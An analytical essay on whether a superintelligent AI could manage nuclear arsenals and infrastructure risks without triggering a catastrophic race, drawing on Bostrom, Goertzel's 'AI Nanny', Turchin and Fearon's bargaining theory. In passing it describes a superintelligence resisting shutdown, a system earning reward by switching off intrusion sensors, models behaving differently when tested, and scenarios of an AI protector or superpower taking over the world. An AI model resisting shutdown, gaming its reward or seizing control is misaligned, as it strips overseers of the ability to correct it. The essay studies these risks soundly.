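# Could a superintelligent system manage a nation's military and other dangers without a catastrophic arms race?

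## The claim and the terms it depends on

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. Some writers have proposed using it to manage a nation's gravest dangers, from nuclear weapons to the software that runs waterworks. They claim it could do this better than governments do and keep those dangers in check during the transition, the period between today's AI and a world where superintelligence exists and its role is settled.

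The opposing argument is mostly about the risks of developing a superintelligence. Rival states would rush to build one first and put it to use, and the rush would probably cause a disaster before it could protect anyone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three ways this could happen: a rival could overtake the state that started the race, the race could set off a war, or people could lose control of the AI. One can consistently believe that a superintelligence would manage an arsenal very well and that trying to build one would start a war, so the two questions need separate answers.

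### What a nation has to manage

Here, "national liabilities" means the hazards and obligations a state must manage, not liabilities in the accounting sense. A nuclear arsenal is the clearest military example. It deters attack, but its owner has to guard the warheads, keep the command links working, tell a false alarm from a real one within minutes, and convince rivals that it is not about to fire. The Soviet Union built "dead hand", a system meant to allow retaliation even if an attack had killed the leadership. Rendall and colleagues treat it as a precedent for automating launch decisions.

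One civilian danger is flawed software in power and water systems. Programs open the valves, run the pumps and trip the circuit breakers, and some of them contain errors that nobody has found yet. Whoever finds an error first can repair it or use it to cut off a city's water. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) lists securing critical infrastructure among the things that more capable and well-aligned systems could help with.

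Civilian work such as repairing a waterworks is somewhat easier than improving a nuclear force, because it doesn't threaten other countries the way a stronger nuclear force threatens its targets. But a system that can find flaws at home can also find them abroad, including in a rival's military command systems, so a rival may have trouble telling a national repair programme from preparation for an attack.

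### Terms for the machine

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as skilled people. A single system that could draft a treaty, audit a bank and write the control software for a dam as well as good professionals would be on its way to qualifying. A chess program would not, however strong, because it only plays chess. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, calls AGI the lab's long-term goal, though its exact definition remains unsettled.

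Forecasters need a definition they can check, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding one. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. A system that excelled at mathematics would still not qualify if it did a probation officer's work poorly.

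Superintelligence lies well beyond AGI. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far above people as people are above frogs. A system would count as superintelligent if it could run a country's diplomacy, military planning and weapons research at once, each far better than the best human staff. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because an AI that is good at AI research could help build a better AI researcher, which could then help build an even better one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and a very fast version of it an intelligence explosion. The worry for rival states is that a lead of a few months could become enormous before anyone had time to respond.

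Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its makers or users intend. Suppose engineers reward a system for reducing the number of intrusions recorded on a power grid. The system might make the grid more secure, or it might earn the same reward by switching off the sensors that record intrusions. Good behaviour during training is weak evidence that a system has the intended goal, since many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Testing also helps less than one would hope because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, the leading systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

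### Terms for the rivalry

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Missile submarines that no enemy can find provide it. When both sides have this capability, neither gains much by striking first. This contributes a good deal to strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis or to build up arms quickly.

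Stability can break down even when no state wants it to, because of the security dilemma. What one state does to protect itself makes others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. For example, a state builds missile defences to protect its cities. Its neighbour sees that its own retaliation might no longer get through, so it builds more missiles, and the first state now faces a larger arsenal than before.

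A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all others. An AI that could locate every hostile submarine and mobile launcher, and help shoot down any missiles that remained, might give its owner one. Whether any AI could do this is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues report this view and add that a groundless fear of a disarming strike could still make states quick to use their weapons. That seems right, and it complicates the case for both sides, because governments act on what they believe a rival's AI can do and cannot count AI capabilities the way they count planes.

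The claim has a difficulty, because a machine strong enough to shield one country from every other country's weapons can also, more or less by definition, overpower those countries.

### Adviser, inspector, protector

People who talk about superintelligence "managing" a nation's dangers may have quite different jobs in mind.

The most modest role is adviser to human leaders. During a crisis, a president might ask whether a radar track is really a missile, or what the other side will probably do next, and then decide. The system needs access to secret information and leaders' discussions, but no power to act. Leaders have to trust its honesty and judgement. AI might be freer than people of the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort decisions, and Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, has argued that AGI could steady relations between rivals. Although an adviser has no formal authority, a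 leader with six minutes to choose and too much machine-generated data to read may do whatever it recommends.

A superintelligent system could work between rivals as a negotiator or an inspector. A negotiator would look for terms that both sides prefer to fighting. An inspector would carry out verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. It would need the right to enter a missile base or read a data centre's logs, and to report what it finds, but it would not need the power to punish. Trust would be harder to earn than it is for an adviser, because the side that did not build the system would have to trust it. An inspector made in California would have to convince Beijing that it would report American cheating. Rendall and colleagues allow that AGI could help monitor arms control and could let countries make binding commitments. Such commitments would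 ease the commitment problem, which is a state's inability to bind itself to keep a promise once it has become stronger.

A protector would have power of its own. It could disable a missile, shut down a dangerous laboratory or overrule a government. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel have both explored versions of this idea. People would have to trust a protector almost completely. Leaders can ignore a bad adviser and states can expel a bad inspector, but a superintelligence has a reason to resist being switched off whatever its goals, because it can't achieve much while it is off, so people might get only one chance to choose well.

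How well a system does one of these jobs is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do the others. For example, a model's sensible advice in a simulated crisis is very weak evidence that anyone should put the model in command.

### Four conditions and a journey

The claim holds only if the system is capable enough, is aligned, and has the authority to act, and if rival states either accept it or cannot resist it.

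Capability here means the ability to do the particular job. AI improves unevenly, so a system short of superintelligence might write flawless code and still miss something about a frightened adversary that an experienced diplomat would grasp at once. Intelligence is also not enough by itself. Sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite observe that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production, and a protector can't protect anyone without radars and interceptors.

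Alignment raises the question of whose intentions count. Governments will probably want AI that serves their own interests, so aligning a system with one government can make its rivals less willing to accept it. China, for example, could find a system intolerable because it is perfectly aligned with the United States.

An AI can be given authority only by those who already hold it, and they may not want to hand it over. Several nations have recently given assurances that suggest they won't let AI decide on nuclear launches. There is also a case for leaving authority where it is. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, by Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, argues that humanity will benefit from AI only if people retain meaningful agency alongside it. An AI adviser can easily meet that standard, but a protector that can overrule governments would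 have trouble meeting it at all.

The last condition could hold in two very different situations. Rivals might accept the system because they helped design it, can inspect it, or gain from it. Or they might have no choice. In that case, its owner has a decisive strategic advantage, which rivals would have taken risks to prevent.

All four conditions have to hold together, which can be unlikely even if each one is likely. If, for illustration, each has an 80 per cent chance of holding given that the ones before it do, the chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. If the chance of reaching that point without a catastrophe is also 80 per cent, the overall chance drops to about 33 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but an adviser's odds should be considerably better than a protector's because an adviser needs so little authority and acceptance.

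Most of the disagreement is about that extra factor, the journey. A state that fears losing the race may skimp on safety work. It may also consider a preventive attack, striking now because the rival will probably be stronger later. Rendall and colleagues are fairly cautious about how likely such an attack is, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, can each answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Clear signs of an intelligence explosion on the other side could make one more likely. The complacency that makes war less likely also makes carelessness with the machine more likely. Supporters of MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) hope to use the fear of losing for deterrence, with states threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence.

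Predd and colleagues add a second prerequisite to human agency, a global security architecture that keeps enough stability among competitors for anyone to build the rest. Advocates of a superintelligent protector therefore face a somewhat circular problem, because building it safely requires a fair amount of the stability they want it to provide.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI does a growing share of AI research, though laboratories measure this differently. OpenAI estimated in November that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had completed without human help 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that success ranged from 79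 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users, and that OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that the evaluation group METR measured Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the gain, but outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Google DeepMind's safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model, as summarised by The News International, said that AI writes more than 75 per cent of the lab's production code. About 88 per cent of the lab's code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. By the end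 of November, Kavukcuoglu was nonetheless calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project expect AI that outdoes the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In February 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus, cited in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions and partly because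 the institute surveyed its panel in April and May, months before METR's findings sharply changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. States would have about a year to agree on inspectors and safeguards if the earliest date is right, and a generation if the latest is.

Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's evidence concerns AI doing AI research, and gives little indication of whether that skill will spread to fields where data are hard to collect and success is hard to define. This objection bears directly on national liabilities, because keeping an alliance together and talking a rival down from a nuclear alert are among the least well-defined tasks.

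## Philosophical arguments for one superintelligent protector

One argument for a protector concerns the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) compares superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule and which people might use for war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both it and the later arrival of superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and turns out well, it can protect people from nanotechnology, so they face only the risk from superintelligence itself. Bostrom thought that someone would probably build superintelligence eventually if it is possible, so delay would not remove its risk. He concluded that the overall risk seems lowest if people build it as soon as possible, "with great care".

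Bostrom expected a superintelligent machine to develop weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power" and to be better than people at predicting the results of policies. A protector would need both abilities. He did not explain how the disarming would work, and a country that lost its arsenal this way might not consider it safe. He also warned that the makers might build the machine to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it.

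To check the ordering argument with numbers, suppose nanotechnology has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance. Facing both leaves a 72 per cent chance of survival (0.9 × 0.8), while facing superintelligence alone leaves 80 per cent. Developing superintelligence first gives the better odds whatever the two figures are, provided that it would be just as dangerous later as it is now. That is doubtful, because researchers with another twenty years might reduce the 20 per cent risk considerably.

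### How long to wait

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks, which helps to weigh speed against care. A state risk comes from remaining in an exposed state, so it adds up over time. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Nuclear arsenals also pose a state risk. A step risk, such as switching on a superintelligence, comes from moving into a new state, and people run it once, however long they have waited.

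Suppose that wars, engineered diseases and other dangers together carry a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Suppose also that a superintelligence built today would have a 20 per cent chance of failing catastrophically, but would end the other dangers for good if it succeeded. Building it now gives an 80 per cent chance of lasting safety. The chance of surviving a 20-year wait is 0.998²⁰, or 96.1 per cent. To match the 80 per cent chance from building now, a superintelligence built after the wait would need a success rate of 0.80 / 0.961, or about 83.3 per cent. Waiting is therefore safer only if preparation cuts the failure risk below about 16.7 per cent.

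That is not much to expect from 20 years' work. On these figures, the other dangers would take about 111 years to add up to a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, so someone who cared only about the next century would not build the machine today. People who want to build early can reply that 0.2 per cent a year is too low. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 20 years falls to 81.8 per cent, and preparation would have to cut the failure risk below 2.2 per cent. The case for building early depends heavily on these yearly risks, which nobody can measure well.

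The assumption that a successful protector would end the other dangers also favours building it early. A protector might stop engineered epidemics but not remove the risk of war between two nuclear powers. If it only halved the yearly danger, to 0.1 per cent, waiting 20 years would be safer if the risk of failure fell below about 18.4 per cent in that time.

A race weakens the case further because teams in a hurry skip precautions. If racing raised the failure risk from 20 to 30 per cent, building now would give only a 70 per cent chance of safety, and that figure leaves out the risk that the race starts a war. A race also makes it harder to wait, because a government may accept that everyone would be safer waiting and still rush if it expects its rival to build anyway. The tension can also raise the danger of each year spent waiting, which is a reason to build sooner, but it would be odd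 for a government to rely on that argument if its own project is causing the tension.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 so that the world is ready for it. In the example above, a 14-year delay would carry a 2.8 per cent chance of some other catastrophe, so preparation would have to bring the failure risk below about 17.7 per cent to make up for it.

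### Whose survival counts

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) restates the case for speed. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He says an aligned system could, among other benefits, advise on world-scale decisions, help coordinate efforts to avoid war, and counter new bioweapons.

Most of the benefit in his calculations comes from medicine, however. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 years is 42 years. He counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves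 future generations for later work.

This choice matters more than any of the technical assumptions. In his simplest timing model, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the failure risk today, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Take a failure risk of 20 per cent and suppose that safety work removes a tenth of whatever risk remains each year. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the best delay is about eight months.

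If the aim is to maximise humanity's chance of survival, and other dangers still stand at 0.2 per cent a year, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of success by more than 0.2 per cent of its current value. Bostrom credits this rule to a 2021 model by Binder. The best delay is about 22 years, by which time the failure risk has fallen to about 2 per cent. Ordinary deaths from age and disease are more than ten times as frequent as the catastrophes in the example, so counting them makes waiting look very harmful. Bostrom's recent figures therefore give little support to the case for a superintelligence intended mainly to prevent nuclear war.

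Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time it takes to reach AGI from any pause before fully deploying it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. He therefore tends to favour moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But a rival would probably be most frightened during that pause. Bostrom observes that a leading developer can use its lead to take extra precautions, but that leads are currently only a few months long. He also thinks that systems close to AGI might raise the stakes enough to trigger a major war, which is a reason to keep the pause short.

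A badly run pause could do harm by pushing work into secret programmes, or into the military if a ban exempted national security, and by provoking disputes between states over accusations of cheating. Bostrom says that his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström nevertheless calls the paper accelerationist, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper's forum version expects people to quote its surgery metaphor in favour of speed and ignore the qualifications. That seems likely, especially in a government that already wants to go faster.

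In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) apply the distinction between state and transition risk to technological progress in general. According to Bostrom's summary of an earlier paper, Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth can improve long-run survival even if it raises near-term danger, partly because richer societies spend more on safety. This argument for progress doesn't require a single machine to take charge.

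### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a protector with a limited term. It would delay the Singularity, the point at which self-improving machines would transform the world faster than people could follow, until people understood how to make it go well. He describes the AI Nanny as somewhat more intelligent than people, but suggests the gap might be as large as the one between people and apes. It would have access to surveillance systems across the world and control a huge number of robots.

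The protector would pursue explicit goals its designers had given it. It would have strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly altering its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Among other duties, it would help end disease and scarcity and block any technology that threatened its work. It would also have to listen to thoughtful people who told it it had misunderstood its goals. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

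Goertzel's argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, people can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters.
4. A nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably bring about a good Singularity.
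5. A permanent or very long restraint on new technologies is undesirable.

The argument for a single superintelligent protector is strongest for dangers that a few people can create. Deterrence can't stop a small group from releasing an engineered virus if nobody knows who they are, but a machine that watches every laboratory might. The argument is weaker for nuclear arsenals, which still take a state to build and maintain, and which rival states already watch fairly closely.

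In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) says he chose a 200-year term for the nanny for convenience. If people solved the hard problems after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, which he thinks bearable because life under a working nanny would be pleasant. If they had solved nothing after 200 years, they could launch it again. He also allows for a nanny that would forestall the Singularity "eternally", which is hard to reconcile with his premise that a permanent restraint is undesirable.

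His critics asked why such a machine would not become a dictator. Goertzel replied that power corrupts because of human psychology, and that a system built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to change them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel thought this applied mainly to systems competing with rough equals, which the nanny wouldn't have. But the nanny would have to seek power to do its job, since it must prevent equals from appearing. A more worrying possibility is that it might perfectly keep goals that were slightly wrong from the start.

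### Would a nanny be easier to build?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed that an AI nanny is the easier project. They argued that making it safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI, according to *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019).

Goertzel's partial answer is that the nanny would leave its own design mostly alone. This avoids the problem of a system that keeps rewriting itself into something far more intelligent, which has to preserve its goals through every rewrite. Nobody knew how to guarantee that. The nanny's builders would still have to choose the right goals, get the system to adopt them, and find out whether they had succeeded before giving it control of the robots. The rule about majority opposition shows how hard this is. To follow it, the system would have to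 predict what billions of people would think of a plan they had never heard of, and then act honestly on the prediction. Nobody could overrule it if it failed at either.

The premise also depends on the kind of machine. Goertzel expected the first AGI to have goals that its designers had spelled out. He conceded that turning an AGI into a nanny might be considerably harder if it closely imitated the human brain and its designers poorly understood it. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that learn from data. They aren't copies of brains, but nobody can inspect one and find a list of its goals. This also weakens Bostrom's 2003 argument that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly because giving up its top goal would make that goal harder to achieve. He applied that argument to machines with a definite, explicit top goal.

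The builders of a nanny AI would therefore probably avoid one very difficult problem, but they would still face most of the others. Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection looks stronger now than when they made it.

The restraint on self-improvement also creates a problem, because the nanny would have to stay ahead of every other AI for up to two centuries without becoming much more intelligent itself. When a critic asked how it would recognise a machine smarter than itself, Goertzel compared it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. This assumes that the nanny can monitor all AI development. If it missed one laboratory where AI was already improving AI, that laboratory might produce a system more intelligent than the nanny.

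### One AI, many or none

Most safety proposals explain how to make a particular AI safe. Turchin and colleagues point out that this doesn't stop someone else from building a dangerous one, so they look for solutions that would cover every AI on Earth. They sort these mainly by how many advanced AIs the world would end up with.

A world could have no superintelligent AI if states banned advanced AI or restricted something scarce that it needs, such as chip factories, of which there were about 200 when they wrote. They doubt that anything short of a powerful world government could enforce this. A world could also have one superintelligent AI, which would prevent others from appearing, or many, which would together be stronger than any single AI that turned dangerous and could police it. They also consider a fourth possibility, in which people become part of the AI or control it from inside,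 for example through computer models of human minds.

Bostrom's and Goertzel's protectors are both "one AI" solutions. The simplest AI nanny that Turchin and colleagues describe is a surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. A more capable nanny would rely on enormous amounts of data, and an international project similar to CERN, the physics laboratory that European states run jointly, might build it. They also describe a police force made of narrow AIs, each limited to a small range of tasks.

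In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin works out the police version in more detail. The intelligence service of a nuclear superpower would use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, for instance by finding all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or hacking the software that controls them. The superpower would then take over the world, set up global surveillance of AI research, nuclear weapons and biological dangers, and either ban advanced AI or develop it slowly. Turchin calls this the logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, but says he doesn't recommend it.

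The superpower would have to know that it was ahead. Turchin recalls that in 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that the atomic bomb was no longer a secret, which left others unsure how far the Soviets had got. He thinks an advantage in intelligence-gathering would be easier to confirm. The British codebreakers of the Second World War could infer that Germany had nothing comparable, because otherwise it would have switched to harder codes. He also expects any such advantage to last no more than a year. A government that had to decide within a year whether it could safely disarm everyone else would be under great pressure to persuade itself that it could, and a mistake could start a world war.

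The plan shows how hard it is to get a protector that is safe both to build and to install. Narrow AI is easier to control than superintelligence but gives a smaller advantage, which Turchin expects would make a takeover riskier and possibly more violent. A superintelligence might need much less violence, or none, but its makers would have to trust it far more.

### People and states that did not choose it

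Even a perfectly aligned protector would need some right to rule. Goertzel accepts that an AI nanny would more or less require a world government. Either one party would install the nanny without asking anyone's permission, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate much more than they do now. He finds the idea odious, and says government is odious too but apparently necessary.

The comparison is fair up to a point, since most people live under governments they never personally agreed to. But people can vote out or overthrow a government, and they couldn't do either to an AI nanny. Goertzel's entire reply is "Oops" when he imagines someone discovering a fatal flaw just after the launch.

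His rule about majority opposition would give individuals some protection, but states very little. A country with 4 per cent of the world's population could lose its nuclear arsenal with the approval of nearly everyone else. That might be just, but its government would be very unlikely to agree to it in advance.

The 200-year limit is meant to address fears of permanent rule, but nobody would be strong enough to enforce it, so people would have to rely on the nanny to step down. Even then, control would pass to a more intelligent AI rather than return to people. The builders might also secretly make the nanny obey them. Goertzel suggests that the fear of capture and torture by suspicious rivals would discourage this. He also makes the much better suggestion that an open, international and democratic project would make it less likely.

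More recent writers tend to want limits on power in place before a superintelligence exists. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some problems will arrive before any aligned superintelligence can help with them, and that people have to settle how to share power beforehand. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes that an international body, rather than a single protector, control the most powerful computers and models. States would keep the means to stop it, from collective off-switches to, in extreme cases, intervention by one state alone. This guards against tyranny, but a state that can switch off an abusive protector can also switch off one that is about to stop it from attacking a neighbour.

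Installing a protector could also be dangerous before it began to rule. Turchin and colleagues argue that a protector built by the United States would have to prevent China from building a similar AI, which could be an act of war under international law. A state that expected this might launch a nuclear strike first. They cite the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who likewise argued that building a doomsday bomb able to kill all of humanity could provoke others even more than a nuclear attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced MAIM, which relies on rivals responding to such a bid for dominance with sabotage.

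One reply is that the major powers could build the protector together, so that none of them would need to fear that it served only the others. Turchin and colleagues doubt that the powers would do this under present conditions, but think that a terrible accident, such as a computer virus that used AI to wreck infrastructure across the world, might change their minds. That may be true, but governments can't responsibly count on a survivable disaster to frighten them all into cooperating.

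Another reply is to limit what the protector does. Daniel Dewey, whose work Turchin and colleagues discuss, distinguished a proactive AI, which would attack other projects to prevent rival AIs, from a reactive one, which would step in only to keep another AI's rapid growth safe. Rivals should find a reactive system less alarming, although they would have to take its owner's word that it would stay reactive. Turchin and colleagues also suggest that a superintelligent system could gain influence peacefully by finding agreements that benefit every side and offering this skill to anyone who wanted it. This would require much less power, but it would work only if such agreements exist and rival states can trust each other to keep them.

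## Bargaining theory and the case for AI as adviser, negotiator and inspector

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that there is almost always an agreement that both sides would prefer to fighting. War is destructive, so two states close to war could both do better by agreeing to roughly the outcome a war would produce, without the destruction. His explanation of why states sometimes fail to reach such agreements helps to show what an AI adviser, negotiator or inspector could do, because each would address some causes of war but not others.

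### The range of possible settlements

Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory, and call the whole of it 1. Let p be A's chance of winning a war in which the winner takes everything. Let c_A and c_B be what the war would cost each side, as shares of the territory's value. On average, A gets p − c_A from fighting and B gets 1 − p − c_B. A will therefore accept any share above p − c_A, and B will let A have any share below p + c_B. If x is A's share, both sides prefer a settlement to war whenever

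p − c_A < x < p + c_B

This range is as wide as the two sides' costs of war added together, unless it is cut off at 0 or 1. The more a war would cost, the more room there is for a deal. An AI that let A disable B's forces without losing a soldier would narrow the range, because A would then need a better offer to stay at peace.

The argument makes three assumptions. First, p has a true value, even if nobody knows it. Second, leaders do not like taking risks for their own sake. Third, the states can divide what they are fighting over, or make up for an uneven division in some other way. Fearon thinks they usually can. States have sold land and traded one issue against another, and Mafia families have drawn lots for construction contracts. Control of a single superintelligence might be harder to share than a province, although its owner could still share what it produced.

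Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach a deal. One is that they have private information and a motive to lie about it. The other is a commitment problem, where a deal exists but one side could not be trusted to keep it.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose a war over a territory would cost A 0.10 of the territory's value and B 0.15. A thinks its chance of winning is 0.7, while B thinks A's chance is only 0.4. A therefore wants at least 0.60 of the territory, but B will offer at most 0.55, so they can't reach a deal. If both put A's chance at 0.55, A would accept anything above 0.45 and B would concede up to 0.70. Any division in that range would have been better for both than war, but their disagreement about A's chance kept them from seeing it.

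An imperfect adviser could still help. The two estimates differ by 0.30, and the combined cost of war is 0.25, so a deal becomes possible once the disagreement falls below 0.25. If better analysis moved A's estimate to 0.65 and B's to 0.45, A would want at least 0.55 and B would offer up to 0.60.

How much an AI adviser can help depends on why the two sides disagree. Rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so leaders who disagree must have different information or be reasoning badly. Fearon suspected that bad reasoning might be the more important cause of disagreements about military strength. He knew of no clear case in which leaders took a rival's firmness in a crisis as a sign that their own side was more likely to lose. A good AI adviser could point out that kind of mistake without access to the rival's secrets.

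Secrets are harder to deal with. Before the war of 1904, Russia badly underestimated the Japanese military. Japan could not correct this by announcing that its forces were good, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan. Fearon also analysed a simple crisis in which one state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. Letting the other state talk first, without giving up or risking anything by what it says, changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, since a weak state would say whatever a strong one says. A negotiator that only passes messages would have the same trouble, however eloquent it was. AI mediators have helped people find common ground in experiments, but a government preparing for war has much more reason than those participants to mislead its mediator.

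In principle, both sides could give a machine their war plans, and it could publish only its estimate of p and then erase everything else, which no human diplomat can do. Both sides would have to trust the machine not to leak, and it would have to detect false plans. Even the estimate alone might reveal too much. If it had favoured Japan, Russia would have known to look for whatever it had missed.

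### Fear of falling behind

Now suppose both sides agree about the odds. A's chance of winning is 0.5 today, and both know it will soon rise to 0.9. If B fights now, it can expect 1 − 0.5 − 0.15, or 0.35. If B waits, A will accept nothing less than 0.9 − 0.10, or 0.80, which leaves B with at most 0.20. Assuming that later settlement would last, B does better to fight now.

This is wasteful for both. A gets only 0.40 from the war, so it would gladly promise B 0.40 for ever and keep 0.60. But B knows that A will want to renegotiate once it is stronger, and nobody can stop it. The problem arises even if A is not greedy and plans no attack. Fearon observes that the declining state in this situation fears "the peace it will have to accept" later. His example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Even if Russia had wanted to promise restraint,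 nobody could have enforced the promise.

Better forecasts don't remove this motive and can strengthen it, because a government that was unsure whether its rival would pull ahead now knows that the rival will. A superintelligence might also cause the shift in power that it forecasts. If America's adviser could design weapons and run a cyberwar, China would have reason to fear it however good its advice was, and an accurate Chinese forecaster would tell Beijing so. In some mathematical models of AI races, more information about a rival's progress can likewise increase the danger.

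A related problem arises when striking first gives a large advantage. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In his model, no peaceful deal is stable if the gap between a state's chance of winning when it attacks first and its chance when it is attacked first is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. With the costs above, that would happen if A's chance were 0.70 when it struck first and 0.40 when it was struck first. Fearon doubts that so large an advantage has often been the whole cause of a war, but a smaller one still narrows the range of stable deals. AI that could cripple a rival's command system in the first minutes of a war would narrow that range.

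Fearon suggests that the rising state limit its new strength or hand some of it over. In the example, if an agreement kept A's later chance of winning below 0.75, at least some later settlements would give B more than the 0.35 it can get by fighting now. A state could do this by slowing its AI programme or sharing the results. Either step would have to be hard to reverse, and the rival would need a way to check it, which an inspector could provide.

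### Kreps's case for a fast and visible transition

Sarah Kreps argues for AI as a shared adviser in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. She thinks great powers stumble into crises mainly because they misread each other. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could bring back that uncertainty because rivals cannot easily see each other's progress.

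Kreps expects AGI to help as forecasting infrastructure. A government considering a blockade could ask how it would affect the other country's politics, or how likely a clash between proxies is to spread. The system would not pick targets or control weapons. She dismisses a single AGI under the United Nations as unrealistic. Instead, governments and companies would build their own systems and agree on how to test them, what assumptions to feed in and how to present the results, while keeping the models themselves private. Kreps thinks AI's often-criticized tendency to make everything sound alike would be a virtue here, because governments with similar forecasts are less likely to surprise each other.

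She concludes that a fast, visible transition would be safer than a long one that is hard to observe. On her view, the most dangerous time is the interval before AGI, when states have powerful systems and must guess how far their rivals have got. This danger is what Bostrom calls a state risk, one that grows the longer the interval lasts.

Her argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, with partly capable forerunners arriving sooner. This timeline fits the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050 but is far later than the AI Futures Project expects. The second is that governments and rival companies can see enough information, such as test results and the scale of training, to track progress even if the designs stay secret. Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence suggest that outsiders may see less than that.

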